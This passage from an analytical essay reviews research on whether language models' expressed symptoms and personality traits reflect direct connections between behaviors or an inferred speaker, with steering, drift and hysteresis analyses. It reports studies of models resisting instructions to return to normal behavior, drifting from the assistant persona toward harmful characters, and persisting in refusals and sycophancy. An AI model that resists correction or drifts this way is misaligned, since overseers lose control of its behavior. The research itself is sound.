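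The method also assumes that steering on a symptom directly affects only that symptom. If steering toward depressed mood also makes answers sound guilty, guilt will rise along with depressed mood. The method doesn't include a link from this steering to guilt, so it may infer one from depressed mood to guilt instead. This overlap is plausible because the two features have similar effects on decisions.

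The strengths of the links could still provide evidence for the network account. If all influence passes through one speaker, and effects are roughly linear, the effect of symptom *i* on symptom *j* is a product

effect of *i* on *j* = a_i · b_j

where a_i is how strongly symptom *i* suggests the depressed speaker and b_j is how strongly this speaker expresses symptom *j*. So if guilt raises low self-esteem twice as much as it raises self-harm, depressed mood should do so too. Direct connections do not have to follow this rule, and clear exceptions to it would count against a single speaker. Adding a manic speaker would require a second product, which makes the test less strict. The researchers have released the scores needed for this check.

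### Resistance to corrective instructions

In the last experiment, the researchers instructed the models to behave normally. They used histories from rounds 25 and 50, in which several symptoms were active together. For comparison, they made histories by steering all 30 answers toward one symptom, which kept the others low. The total strength of the symptoms was similar in both sets of histories.

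The instruction at the end of the prompt either ordered the model to respond normally and neutrally, promised reward or punishment, or asked it to act like a normal AI agent. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B wrote the histories, and all twelve models continued from them.

The instructions only partly suppressed the symptoms when several were active. A single active symptom was much easier to suppress, whichever instruction the researchers used. In one example, a model with one active symptom replied, "I do not experience self-esteem". With several active, the model described itself as unworthy of positive experiences despite the instruction. Larger models followed the instructions better overall, but whether one or several symptoms were active made a bigger difference for them.

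Lee and colleagues use this result against the objection that language models merely keep their text coherent. In their view, a history about a single symptom is more coherent than one about several, so a model that only kept its text coherent should resist more after the single-symptom history. Most of the models below 4 billion parameters did, but the larger ones resisted more after the history with several symptoms. The researchers suggest that models may shift from maintaining coherence to symptom-like computation as they grow.

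But a text can be coherent in its theme or in the person it describes. Someone who expresses guilt whether asked about energy, planning or praise sticks to one theme but is odd. Someone who is sad, pessimistic, unsure of their worth and afraid of risks is easy to recognize as depressed.

The Bayesian account makes the same prediction. Suppose a depressed speaker has a 60 percent chance of having each of the six depressive symptoms, and an ordinary speaker has a 10 percent chance. Finding all six multiplies the odds that the speaker is depressed by more than 46,000. Finding only guilt divides those odds by about ten, because the five missing symptoms outweigh it. An inferred speaker would therefore resist correction more when several symptoms are active, as the larger models did.

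In the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, larger models also reproduced the correlations between people's characteristics better. If larger models are better at inferring speakers, the gap should grow with size. Small models may rely more on repeating recent text, and 30 answers about one symptom give them more similar text to repeat. This would explain the reversed result without assuming a shift toward symptom-like computation.

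The researchers also produced the two sets of histories differently. Steering shaped all 30 answers in the single-symptom histories, but only four in those from round 25 and none in those from round 50. Strong steering can make text unnatural, and a model may be more likely to depart from an unnatural pattern. The researchers matched the strength of the symptoms, but this does not make the texts equally natural.

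### Pattern matching and personas

A simpler objection is that the models only reproduce patterns from their training text. Lee and colleagues accept that this is at least partly true. People who write about guilt often write about worthlessness too, and models learn the association. The researchers reply that their experiments concern the mechanism that produces the result that pattern matching describes.

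People also learn some of the connections between their thoughts from others, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learned connections are not real. But a model can learn from human writing either that guilt leads to feelings of worthlessness or that certain writers express both. *Quantifying depressive mental states with large language models* (2025) reports moderate to strong performance when models estimated depression symptoms from people's descriptions of their thoughts. Models can therefore extract at least some of the information they would need to infer what kind of person is speaking.

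Lee and colleagues argue that persona explanations are too vague to be proved wrong, because "persona" can refer to almost any behavior that resembles a character. Many of these explanations are vague, but the objection does not refute the more precise ones. Bigelow and colleagues derived a formula from the persona idea and tested its predictions on new data, and the hypothesis of a single depressed speaker predicts a definite pattern of effects between symptoms. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cleanly rule out every alternative, and they call their own interpretation coherent and competitive.

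### From symptoms to ordinary traits

The method would work for personality with few changes, because the way effects spread through the text isn't specific to illness. Researchers could train features for liking people, enjoying parties and starting conversations, steer the answers about parties, and see whether the unsteered answers about conversations become more sociable.

The effects may not be as strong for personality traits. Many texts describe depression and mania as sets of symptoms, so a model has ample opportunity to learn either the connections between symptoms or the type of speaker who has them. A link between going to museums and trying unfamiliar food is probably less prominent in the training text.

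For personality, the effects of steering also need to spread more selectively. Depression and mania are largely opposites, so a single contrast between gloomy and elated speakers could produce both clusters. With the Big Five, steering on a sociable component should raise other sociable components and leave most components of conscientiousness unchanged. If steering on any desirable component raised all the others, the result would look more like a single trait of good character than five separate traits.

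A symptom is a departure from normal behavior, and the corrective instructions were to return to normal. Many traits have no normal level, since a chatbot can be talkative or reserved without anything being wrong. Agreeableness does have one, because post-training already makes most chatbots agreeable. Steering a model to be more agreeable would therefore leave little room for the change to spread, but making it less agreeable would create something closer to a symptom.

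The models answered the 30 questions by describing themselves, and in other studies such descriptions predicted behavior poorly. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure is less realistic than an open-ended conversation, in which a model would see more than the last round.

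## Whether expressed traits sustain themselves over long conversations

In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot's earlier replies stay in the context and the user reacts to them, so a style that begins by chance or on request might keep itself going. Suppose a user asks for a few sarcastic replies and then takes the request back. The chatbot should stay sarcastic if sarcastic replies strongly reinforce each other, and soon return to its usual style if they don't.

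### One stable state or two

Borsboom expects symptoms to outlast their trigger only in a strongly connected network. A weakly connected one returns quickly to its healthy state, a tendency he calls resilience.

A single equation shows why the strength of the connections matters so much. Take the Ising network, in which a component is +1 when active and −1 when inactive, and give every pair of components the same positive weight. Let *m* be the average of all the components, so that *m* = 1 means all are active and *m* = −1 means none are. The network is at rest when

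m = tanh(J · m + h)

Here *J* is the total weight of the connections to one component, and *h* is the influence of the external field, such as a user's request. The function tanh converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. The equation ignores chance fluctuations, which matter less as the number of components grows.

Without a push (h = 0), one solution is m = 0, where half the components are active. Each step multiplies a small departure from it by about J. With J = 0.5, the departure halves each time and disappears. When J is greater than 1, it grows until tanh limits it, and the network settles into one of two stable states. For J = 1.5, these are at m of about 0.86 and −0.86, with 93 and 7 percent of the components active.

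The table shows what happens to *m* when a push rises, falls and then reverses. The strongly connected network starts in its inactive state.

| Push h, in order | J = 0.5 | J = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | −0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.1 | −0.19 | 0.80 |
| −0.3 | −0.50 | −0.94 |

With weak connections, the network's activity depends only on the push, but with strong connections it also depends on whether the network was already active, an effect called hysteresis. An inactive network switches on only when the push exceeds 0.21, and an active one switches off only when an opposite push exceeds 0.21. A push of 0.1 therefore leaves either network in its current state.

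Training may also give a behavior a permanent push. If that push is −0.3, even a network with J = 1.5 has only one stable state and returns to it after every disturbance. A model that returns to its default style could therefore have weak connections, strong connections and a strong default, or a fixed latent trait.

Two stable states would rule out a fixed trait as the whole explanation, but they would not prove direct connections. A model that keeps inferring a character from its own replies can also have two stable states, like the harsh critic and the kind reader in the earlier example.

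### Where conversations settle

An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from many starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between two language models in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. The models argued opposite sides of one of 20 controversial topics, and in some debates both were copies of the same model. The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic.

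Debates between copies of the same model started in much the same place for every model, but over the 20 turns they moved toward a region typical of the model debating. This also happened when the researchers assigned no sides, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often commented on the conversation itself, and models that debated it began to do so too. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 percent of the way toward its partners' usual regions, compared with 27 percent for Claude Haiku.

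The paper's separation score is poor evidence that the regions are distinct. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's replies. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as separation, but the score is always above 1 because the squared distance includes the spread of both models' replies. Two models with identical distributions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

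A default style fixed by training would also give each model a typical region. Better evidence for a strongly connected network would be one model ending in two different regions depending on how the conversation began.

Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's 2025 report that over 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned the other's warmth slightly more strongly. However, when Ko and Geiping had models hold discussions without assigned sides, opinions settled at a level typical of each model and did not become steadily more extreme.

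Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured persistence from one reply to the next. Three open models answered series of questions, and the researchers recorded refusals, factual errors and sycophancy. Their measure adds two probabilities:

trace = P(present | present before) + P(absent | absent before)

The trace is 1 if the previous reply has no effect on the next one. It averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusals. On one set of questions, the models refused 89 percent of the time after a refusal and 30 percent of the time after an answer, which gives a trace of 1.59.

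Even this much persistence fades quickly. In a two-state model like this one, the effect of the starting state is multiplied by the trace minus 1 at each turn. With a trace of 1.59, only 7 percent of the effect remains after five turns. Some of the persistence may come from the order of the questions rather than the earlier replies, because the researchers put similar questions next to each other. A model may refuse twice in a row because both questions are about weapons. The persistence weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions, which is consistent with this explanation.

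Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether models move further and further from a goal during a conversation. They had models play customers of shops and airlines and measured the distance *D* between each model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1. The distance fluctuated around a steady level, which they estimated by fitting a straight line:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b · D_t

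If *b* is negative, large distances tend to shrink, and the line predicts no change at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this distance was 20.4. Reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it to 17.6.

Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative *b* as a restoring force. But random noise around a constant level also gives a negative *b*, because a lower value usually follows an unusually high one. The method also cannot find a second stable state, because a straight line crosses zero only once. In the network with J = 1.5, the change from one step to the next, tanh(1.5m) − m, is zero at three values of *m*.

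### Drift from the default character

Persona drift is a change in the character a model expresses during a conversation, away from the one its developer trained or a user assigned. Lu and colleagues measured it with a direction in the model's activations that they call the Assistant Axis. They found this direction by averaging a model's activations while it answered as itself and subtracting its average activations while it played other roles, drawn from 275 candidates. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are at the Assistant end of the axis, and roles such as ghost and bard are at the other. Steering away from the Assistant end made models more likely to adopt another identity, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

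The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The three models stayed close to their default character when the users asked for help with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The drift seems to depend mainly on what the user writes. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis. Messages that disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on itself led to replies far from the default, while requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near it.

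By contrast, the latest message explained only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The user could still be causing the movement despite this low figure. For example, if a user has been distressed for five turns, a sixth distressed message predicts a position far from the default but no further movement.

These results do not rule out reinforcement, because the simulated users read the model's replies before writing their next message. An unusually intimate reply could lead to a more intimate question, which would then appear in the analysis as the user's influence.

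Lu and colleagues also prevented drift by correcting a model's activations whenever they moved too far from the Assistant end of the axis. The correction reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent when prompts assigned the model a harmful character, without reducing its scores on ability tests. Position on the axis therefore affects behavior, but the experiment does not show what causes the drift.

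Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026, *ContextEcho*) found that coding sessions did cause drift. They copied the context at several points in real sessions with coding assistants and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. In a fresh chat, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

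After one session with thousands of steps, 17 of 23 models sounded less like their usual assistant by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across 57 sessions, the average difference for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165, and AI judges from five model families disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the default, but they measured activations in much shorter conversations, so their finding does not necessarily contradict these results.

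The drift was already present at the first measurement in each session and declined slightly afterwards, which counts against gradual reinforcement. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the drift did not depend on a particular history of replies. Replacing the conversation with a summary, which happened 169 times, did not reliably change the drift.

Nearly all the models returned to their usual manner after a single inserted exchange of about 78 tokens, which reminded them that they were AI assistants without preferences and showed them how to format a command. Evidently, later text can outweigh earlier text that is still in the context. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues instead that drift can slow but not reverse unless someone clears the context, because the old text remains there. Since the reminder told the models that they had no preferences,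 their recovery does not show that the drift would have ended by itself.

### Assigned styles that fade

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found that two of three models instructed to be sarcastic became less so as conversations continued. If sarcastic replies strongly reinforced each other, the instruction should have become easier to follow. Every model answered the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, in its default style, as a sarcastic adviser and as a cold one. The messages were fixed in advance, so the simulated users could not react to the sarcasm or coldness.

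An AI judge scored all 90,000 replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The measures used for the sarcastic adviser were harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication, and those for the cold adviser were empathic language and human-likeness. The table gives the average distance from the same model's default style.

| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
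|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

This looks like a set point, a level that a system returns to. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their sarcasm, although their context contained many sarcastic replies. All three models also became warmer when they were supposed to be cold. Any reinforcement was therefore too weak to overcome whatever pulled the models toward their defaults.

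That pull varied in strength with the subject of the conversation. Over 100 turns, the distance between the sarcastic and default styles fell by 0.67 points in conversations about entertainment and by 1.55 in those about finance, medicine and mental health. Models may be less likely to mock someone who is ill, even when instructed to.

Gemini stayed almost as sarcastic as it began, which a network theorist could cite as support, but it may have just followed the instruction better. The researchers also dropped older messages from long conversations, so some of the other models' decline in sarcasm could have come from losing their earlier sarcastic replies.

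The averages also don't show how individual conversations changed. In a strongly connected network, each conversation might switch suddenly from sarcastic to normal once the instruction lost enough influence. If the switches happened at different turns, the average over 100 conversations would still decline smoothly. The scores for individual conversations could show whether this happened.

### Separating the causes of drift

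These results suggest four possible causes of drift, which can also act together. A model's own words may reinforce a style, its instructions may lose influence, the user may push it toward another style, or training may have given it a default that it returns to. Each suggests a different experiment:

| Possible cause | Change to the conversation | Expected result if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
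| The model's own words | Replace its earlier replies with neutral ones | The drift largely disappears |
| Fading instructions | Repeat them just before the next reply | The assigned style returns |
| The user's contribution | Replace the user's messages with neutral ones | The drift largely disappears |
| A default fixed by training | Start with different styles but use the same user messages | The styles move toward the same default |

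Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested the effect of repeating instructions. Four models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and AI judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the full description of the student reduced drift by 35 to 38 percent, and a short reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 percent.

Fading instructions therefore seem to explain part of the drift. Their effect may be larger than measured, because each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply. The most effective treatment used a separate model to identify which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and tell the "student" how to correct them. This reduced drift by 87 percent, but such specific instructions would probably work whatever had caused the drift.

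Several experiments have altered models' earlier replies, though they measured answer quality, not personality. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced earlier replies in real conversations with a short placeholder and kept the user's messages. They found that models often repeated errors and habits of style from earlier replies that were left in. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a different method, and the model kept a setting from the old method that caused a bug. Without its previous reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

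In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations where users revealed a task bit by bit. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a smaller sample, they also repeated the word to match the length of the original replies. Scores rose by 0.068 with the repeated word and 0.069 with the single word, so the gain did not come from shortening the context.

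Some earlier replies also had more influence than others. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. Most replacements made no difference, but 64 percent of the conversations contained at least one reply whose replacement improved the result. If style works the same way, a few striking replies may matter more than how many replies share a style.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a more precise design, giving models a false history in which a chosen share of their earlier answers is wrong. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Errors in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, so reasoning might also make a style less likely to reinforce itself.

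In the closest experiment on personality, Sandhan and colleagues falsified earlier questionnaire answers, but they used only the neutral option. A proper test would replace sarcastic replies with ordinary ones and check whether the sarcasm then fades faster. The replacements would need to be replies that the same model wrote in its default style, because a chatbot that answers every message with "Acknowledged" seems cold.

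### Hysteresis and slow fading

No study appears to have shown hysteresis in the traits that language models express. Showing it would require strengthening an influence on the model in small steps, weakening it again, and finding that behavior at the same strength differs between the two phases. Lee and colleagues came closest, finding that their models' symptoms persisted after steering ended, but they did not reduce the steering gradually, and the symptoms were not ordinary traits. Bigelow and colleagues observed sudden shifts as examples of a persona accumulated, but they measured only the change into the persona, not the change back.

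Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, reports hysteresis, but a program outside the language model produced it. The program kept a mood score, updated it by a fixed rule, and described the current mood to the model before each reply. In a scripted 25-turn conversation, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14.

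Subaharan measured hysteresis as the area between the curves for the mood's fall and recovery. The area was zero when the program stored no mood, 4.4 when the program stored the mood without momentum, and 21.2 when it added strong momentum. The program's rule therefore created the effect. A slow recovery can also produce such an area, so the result does not show that the system had two stable states.

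Slow fading could look like a second stable state in ordinary conversations too, because earlier replies stay in the context. Suppose each reply is half as sarcastic as the average of all the replies before it. After 20 fully sarcastic replies, the next one is 50 percent sarcastic. Sarcasm is still at 41 percent ten replies later and 25 percent 60 replies later, although it will eventually disappear. To test for a second stable state, an experimenter could start one conversation with sarcastic replies and another with polite ones, send the same user messages in both, and check whether the two styles eventually converge.

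## Experiments that could tell the two accounts apart

Four experiments could help show whether one behavior affects another directly or only by changing what the model infers about the speaker. No published study seems to have run any of them in full for personality traits, so the predictions below come from the two accounts. Steering studies provide partial evidence.

### Blocking the trait direction

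Suppose a chatbot has given a blunt verdict on a poem, and the user then mentions a bad day. Does the verdict make an unsympathetic reply more likely, and if so, by what route? To find out, an experimenter needs a direction *d* of length 1 in the internal activations that tracks agreeableness. With a gentle verdict in the context, the activations have an average position p₀ along this direction. The experimenter then puts the blunt verdict back and, while the model writes its next reply, resets each activation *h* to that position:

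h ← h − (d · h − p₀) · d

Everything at right angles to *d* stays the same. If the inferred character produces the whole effect and *d* captures it, the model should be as sympathetic as after the gentle verdict. If there is a direct connection, the model should remain less sympathetic.

Suppose the reply is unsympathetic 18 percent of the time after a gentle verdict and 50 percent of the time after a blunt one, and blocking lowers the second figure to 30 percent. On the log-odds scale, blocking has removed 56 percent of the effect. The other 44 percent could come from direct influence or from a part of the character that *d* doesn't capture.

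There is a serious risk that the block will miss part of the character. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) cites a proof that steering directions are not uniquely identifiable, so success at steering doesn't show that a direction is the right one to block. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* extracted a joint direction for each of twelve pairs of tendencies, such as being both inventive and logical. Combining the separate directions for the two tendencies only partly reproduced the joint direction. Blocking extraversion and agreeableness separately might therefore not stop the model from inferring a charming bully.

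Text and steering may also affect a model in different ways. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared activations by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Prompts describing a persona produced similar activations with or without example dialogues (0.83 to 0.92). Steering toward the same persona produced activations quite different from the prompted ones (0.11 to 0.20). An experimenter should therefore compute *d* from contexts with blunt and gentle replies, and use other behaviors for the test.

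The opposite mistake is to block too much. If *d* partly encodes sympathy itself, resetting it would restore sympathy even if the blunt verdict were directly connected to sympathy. The experimenter can check for this by telling the model to be unsympathetic while *d* is blocked. If the model can't comply, the result is not evidence about the route. Blocking may also be too weak. In small Llama models, *The Steerable Self* found that adding a direction changed Big Five traits more reliably than removing it did.

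A better version of the experiment would block more and more directions and compare the effects with those of blocking equal numbers of random directions. If blocking a handful of directions removed the effect on every related behavior, but the model could still show those behaviors when instructed to, that would strongly support the inferred character account.

### The pattern of influence

An experimenter could also put each of several behaviors into the context in turn and measure how the log-odds of every other behavior change in the next reply. Write E_ij for the effect of behavior *i* on behavior *j*. If all influence passes through one trait, behavior *i* shifts the trait by a_i, its sender strength. A shift of one unit changes the log-odds of *j* by b_j, its receiver strength. As in the calculation for the depressed speaker, the effect is a product:

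E_ij = a_i · b_j

Now take two senders, *i* and *k*, and two other behaviors as receivers, *j* and *l*. Then

E_ij · E_kl = E_il · E_kj

because both sides equal a_i · a_k · b_j · b_l. The experimenter can check this without knowing any of the strengths. Effects of a behavior on itself don't enter the comparison, which is convenient because a model may simply repeat its own phrases.

Take four sociable behaviors with sender strengths of 0.2 for jokes, 0.1 for compliments, 0.3 for personal questions and 0.4 for small talk. Their receiver strengths are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A single trait then gives these effects:

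| Behavior in the context | Jokes | Compliments | Questions | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Compliments | 0.05 | – | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Questions | 0.15 | 0.30 | – | 0.60 |
| Small talk | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | – |

With jokes and compliments as senders, the crossed products are 0.30 × 0.20 and 0.40 × 0.15, which both equal 0.06. The other five pairs of senders also give matching products.

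In a network, jokes and small talk might reinforce each other, as might compliments and questions, with little influence between the two pairs:

| Behavior in the context | Jokes | Compliments | Questions | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Compliments | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Questions | 0.05 | 0.40 | – | 0.10 |
| Small talk | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – |

The same two products are now 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. A mismatch this large would rule out a single trait. Equal products would be weaker evidence for one, since a network whose connections all have the same strength also produces them.

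The test can give the wrong answer when effects are large. In the example of the harsh critic and the kind reader, suppose that critics also mock 50 percent of the time and kind readers 1 percent. One remark raises the probability of the critic from 10 to 50 percent, and another raises it from 10 to 90 percent. The two remarks raise the log-odds of bluntness by 1.52 and 3.03, and those of mockery by 1.70 and 2.57. The crossed products differ, at 3.90 and 5.15, even though both remarks affect both behaviors only through one inferred character. The experimenter therefore needs examples that change each behavior only a little.

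The first reply is the best one to measure. Over many replies, jokes may lead to small talk, and small talk to compliments. As these indirect effects accumulate, the strongest overall pattern in the network dominates, and the table starts to look like one produced by a single trait.

If there are several latent traits, each effect is a sum of products, one for each trait, and the crossed products no longer have to match. With four behaviors, a two-trait model has twelve independent numbers to fit twelve effects, so it can reproduce almost any table, including the network table above. With eight behaviors, it has only 28 independent numbers to fit 56 effects, which makes the test somewhat more informative, but each additional trait weakens the test again.

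*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing measurement. The researchers steered three open models toward about 50 behaviors each and had an AI judge score the replies on 67 behaviors, such as initiative and conciseness. One pattern, running from elaborate to terse replies, explained about 64 percent of the variance in the effects of steering. If a single trait produced these effects, one pattern should explain all of the variance apart from noise and distortions of scale. But roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when the researchers removed the pattern.

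The signs of the effects are stronger evidence against a single trait. When two behaviors significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of pairs. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more, while steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. A single trait should not produce such pairs. Steering toward each behavior raises that behavior. If this also works through the trait, a_i · b_i and a_j · b_j are both positive. Their product equals E_ij · E_ji, so the two effects must have the same sign. Pairs with opposite signs also count against a network with equally strong connections in both directions, but several traits could produce them.

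These effects come from steering, so they do not show how a joke in the context affects later replies. Testing that would require repeating the experiment with behaviors placed in the context and measuring their effects on the log-odds scale.

### Overlap between trait directions

Evidence on the Big Five is mixed. *Persona Non Grata* found an average cosine between the five trait directions of about 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 in Gemma 3 27B. Averages this low don't establish that the directions are nearly independent, because positive and negative overlaps cancel. The neuroticism direction, for example, had a negative cosine with those for conscientiousness and extraversion.

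Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted a direction for each end of the five traits and found some strong overlaps. "Calm" and "dependable" had a cosine of 0.75, and "nervous" and "careless" had a cosine of 0.60. Steering toward nervousness raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 on a 100-point scale and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The side effect was about 18 percent as large as the main effect. Treating the scores as percentages and converting them to log-odds raises that figure to 38 percent, because carelessness started so close to zero. The choice of scale can therefore affect how independent the traits appear.

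Feng and colleagues also report that compassion and extraversion are nearly independent. With steering toward "outgoing" held constant, each unit of steering toward "compassionate" changed agreeableness by about 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6. But agreeableness was already at 91 points, which left little room for a main effect.

Other studies find stronger dependence. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) describes the dependence between Big Five directions as substantial in two model families. According to Ong and colleagues, it also shows that steering on one trait still affects others after the directions are placed at right angles. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the traits occupy a shared subspace with few dimensions, although five directions can span at most five dimensions. *Controllable and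 explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply steering on several traits at once fails because the directions interfere.

Overlap between directions is a poor guide to the effects of steering. In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, similarity between directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot predict that steering toward one behavior raises a second while steering toward the second lowers the first.

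In people, conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) checked whether steering on one trait moved others in the same pattern. It did in 46 percent of cases, and no model reproduced the whole pattern. A case counted only if four correlations had the right sign. That would happen 6 percent of the time if the signs were random and independent, so 46 percent is far above chance on that assumption, but the signs are unlikely to be independent. *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar changes in other traits when the conversation itself shifts one trait.

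A single source can move many traits at once. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), adding one invented word to the instructions of a specially trained model raised Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy to near the top of the scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness fell, and extraversion and neuroticism rose. The word could be acting through a common cause, but it could equally be activating several components of a network.

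Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest example of a trait-like internal variable. They changed one feature per trait in an 8-billion-parameter model and had the model give advice in many situations. It chose the extraverted option 45 percent of the time without intervention, 66 percent with the feature raised and 40 percent with it lowered. For openness, the share moved only between 52 and 54 percent. In tests of social intelligence, raising extraversion improved expressive skill but worsened attention to detail.

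One variable can therefore affect many behaviors. However, the search used examples spread evenly over the six narrower parts of each trait, which favors broad features over narrow ones. The study also didn't test whether a behavior in the context works through these features, as the blocking experiment would.

### Chosen and forced replies

The provenance test keeps the text the same and changes its stated source. The context might contain a blunt verdict with a note attributing it to the model itself, to another assistant, or to a program that inserted a reply at random.

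If the model infers a character, a reply it generated itself should affect its later replies most, and a randomly inserted reply should not affect them at all. In the harsh critic example, one blunt reply raises the chance of another from 18 to 50 percent. If the model treats the reply as inserted by a program regardless of character, the chance should stay at 18 percent. If it assigns a 50 percent probability to insertion by a program that always inserts a blunt reply, the chance should rise to 23 percent.

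The comparison with another assistant is less useful. The bad-advice experiments already showed that presentation matters greatly, and a network theorist can accept this because another speaker's bluntness is not an active component of the model. A forced reply, however, appears in the model's own turn, and by Borsboom's definition, a causal connection still works when an outsider activates the component. A simple network theory therefore predicts that forced and chosen replies have the same effect.

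The note itself can affect the model, for example by making it suspicious or unusually polite. The experimenter should therefore add the same notes to a gentle verdict and compare the difference between blunt and gentle verdicts under each note. All the verdicts should again be replies written by the same model.

A model may also ignore the note and infer a critic even from a forced reply, which is the mistake Ortega and colleagues described. Equal effects are therefore only weak evidence for a network. To strengthen this evidence, the experimenter could first have each model play the game with the prize and the frog, and keep only the models that treat a random choice of box as uninformative.

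### Suppressing one behavior

In the repair test, several related behaviors are already active, and the experimenter suppresses one of them. Suppose a chatbot has been joking, paying compliments, asking personal questions and making small talk. The experimenter cuts the jokes from its earlier replies and from each new reply before the conversation continues. With the strengths from the two tables, the accounts make these predictions for small changes:

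| Explanation | Without jokes | Without compliments |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trait | Nothing else falls | Nothing else falls |
| Inferred character | Compliments, questions and small talk fall in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4 | Jokes, questions and small talk fall in the ratio 1 : 3 : 4 |
| Network | Mainly small talk falls | Mainly questions fall |

If the behaviors come from an inferred character, suppressing jokes can also reduce other behaviors, because fewer jokes mean less evidence that the speaker is sociable. Questions and small talk then fall in the ratio 3 to 4, whichever behavior is suppressed. But in a network, the behavior that falls most depends on which one the experimenter suppresses.

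The method used to suppress jokes can affect the result. An instruction not to joke may imply that the speaker is serious. Discarding every reply that contains a joke and drawing a new one is also misleading, because the remaining replies may come from moments when the model was less sociable overall. Cutting only the joke avoids both problems, but may still change the reply's tone or shorten it. As a comparison, the experimenter can cut equally long sentences that express none of the four behaviors.

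Wu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *GGMNIRA as a Gaussian Graphical Model Extension of the NodeIdentifyR Algorithm*, describe the same problem in people, where an attempt to change one component may change a group of them. Their method avoids this by simulating the change. It takes a network estimated from people's answers, shifts the expected level of one component and calculates how much the whole network would change. They present the results as model-based expectations, not confirmed causal effects. In a language model, an experimenter can actually make the change and compare the result with such a simulation.

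Strong evidence for a character can hide the effect. After three blunt replies, the model in the earlier example assigns a 99 percent probability to playing the critic. Removing one of those replies lowers the chance of another blunt reply only from 89 to 82 percent, and a drop this small could be mistaken for evidence of a fixed trait. The test should therefore begin while the behaviors are only moderately active.

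### A character with some direct connections

A mixed result is quite likely. Models clearly infer things about speakers, but they also learn that some behaviors follow others, as an apology often leads to an offer of help. As in the hybrid models for questionnaires, one can add a direct connection to the effect of the character:

E_ij = a_i · b_j + w_ij

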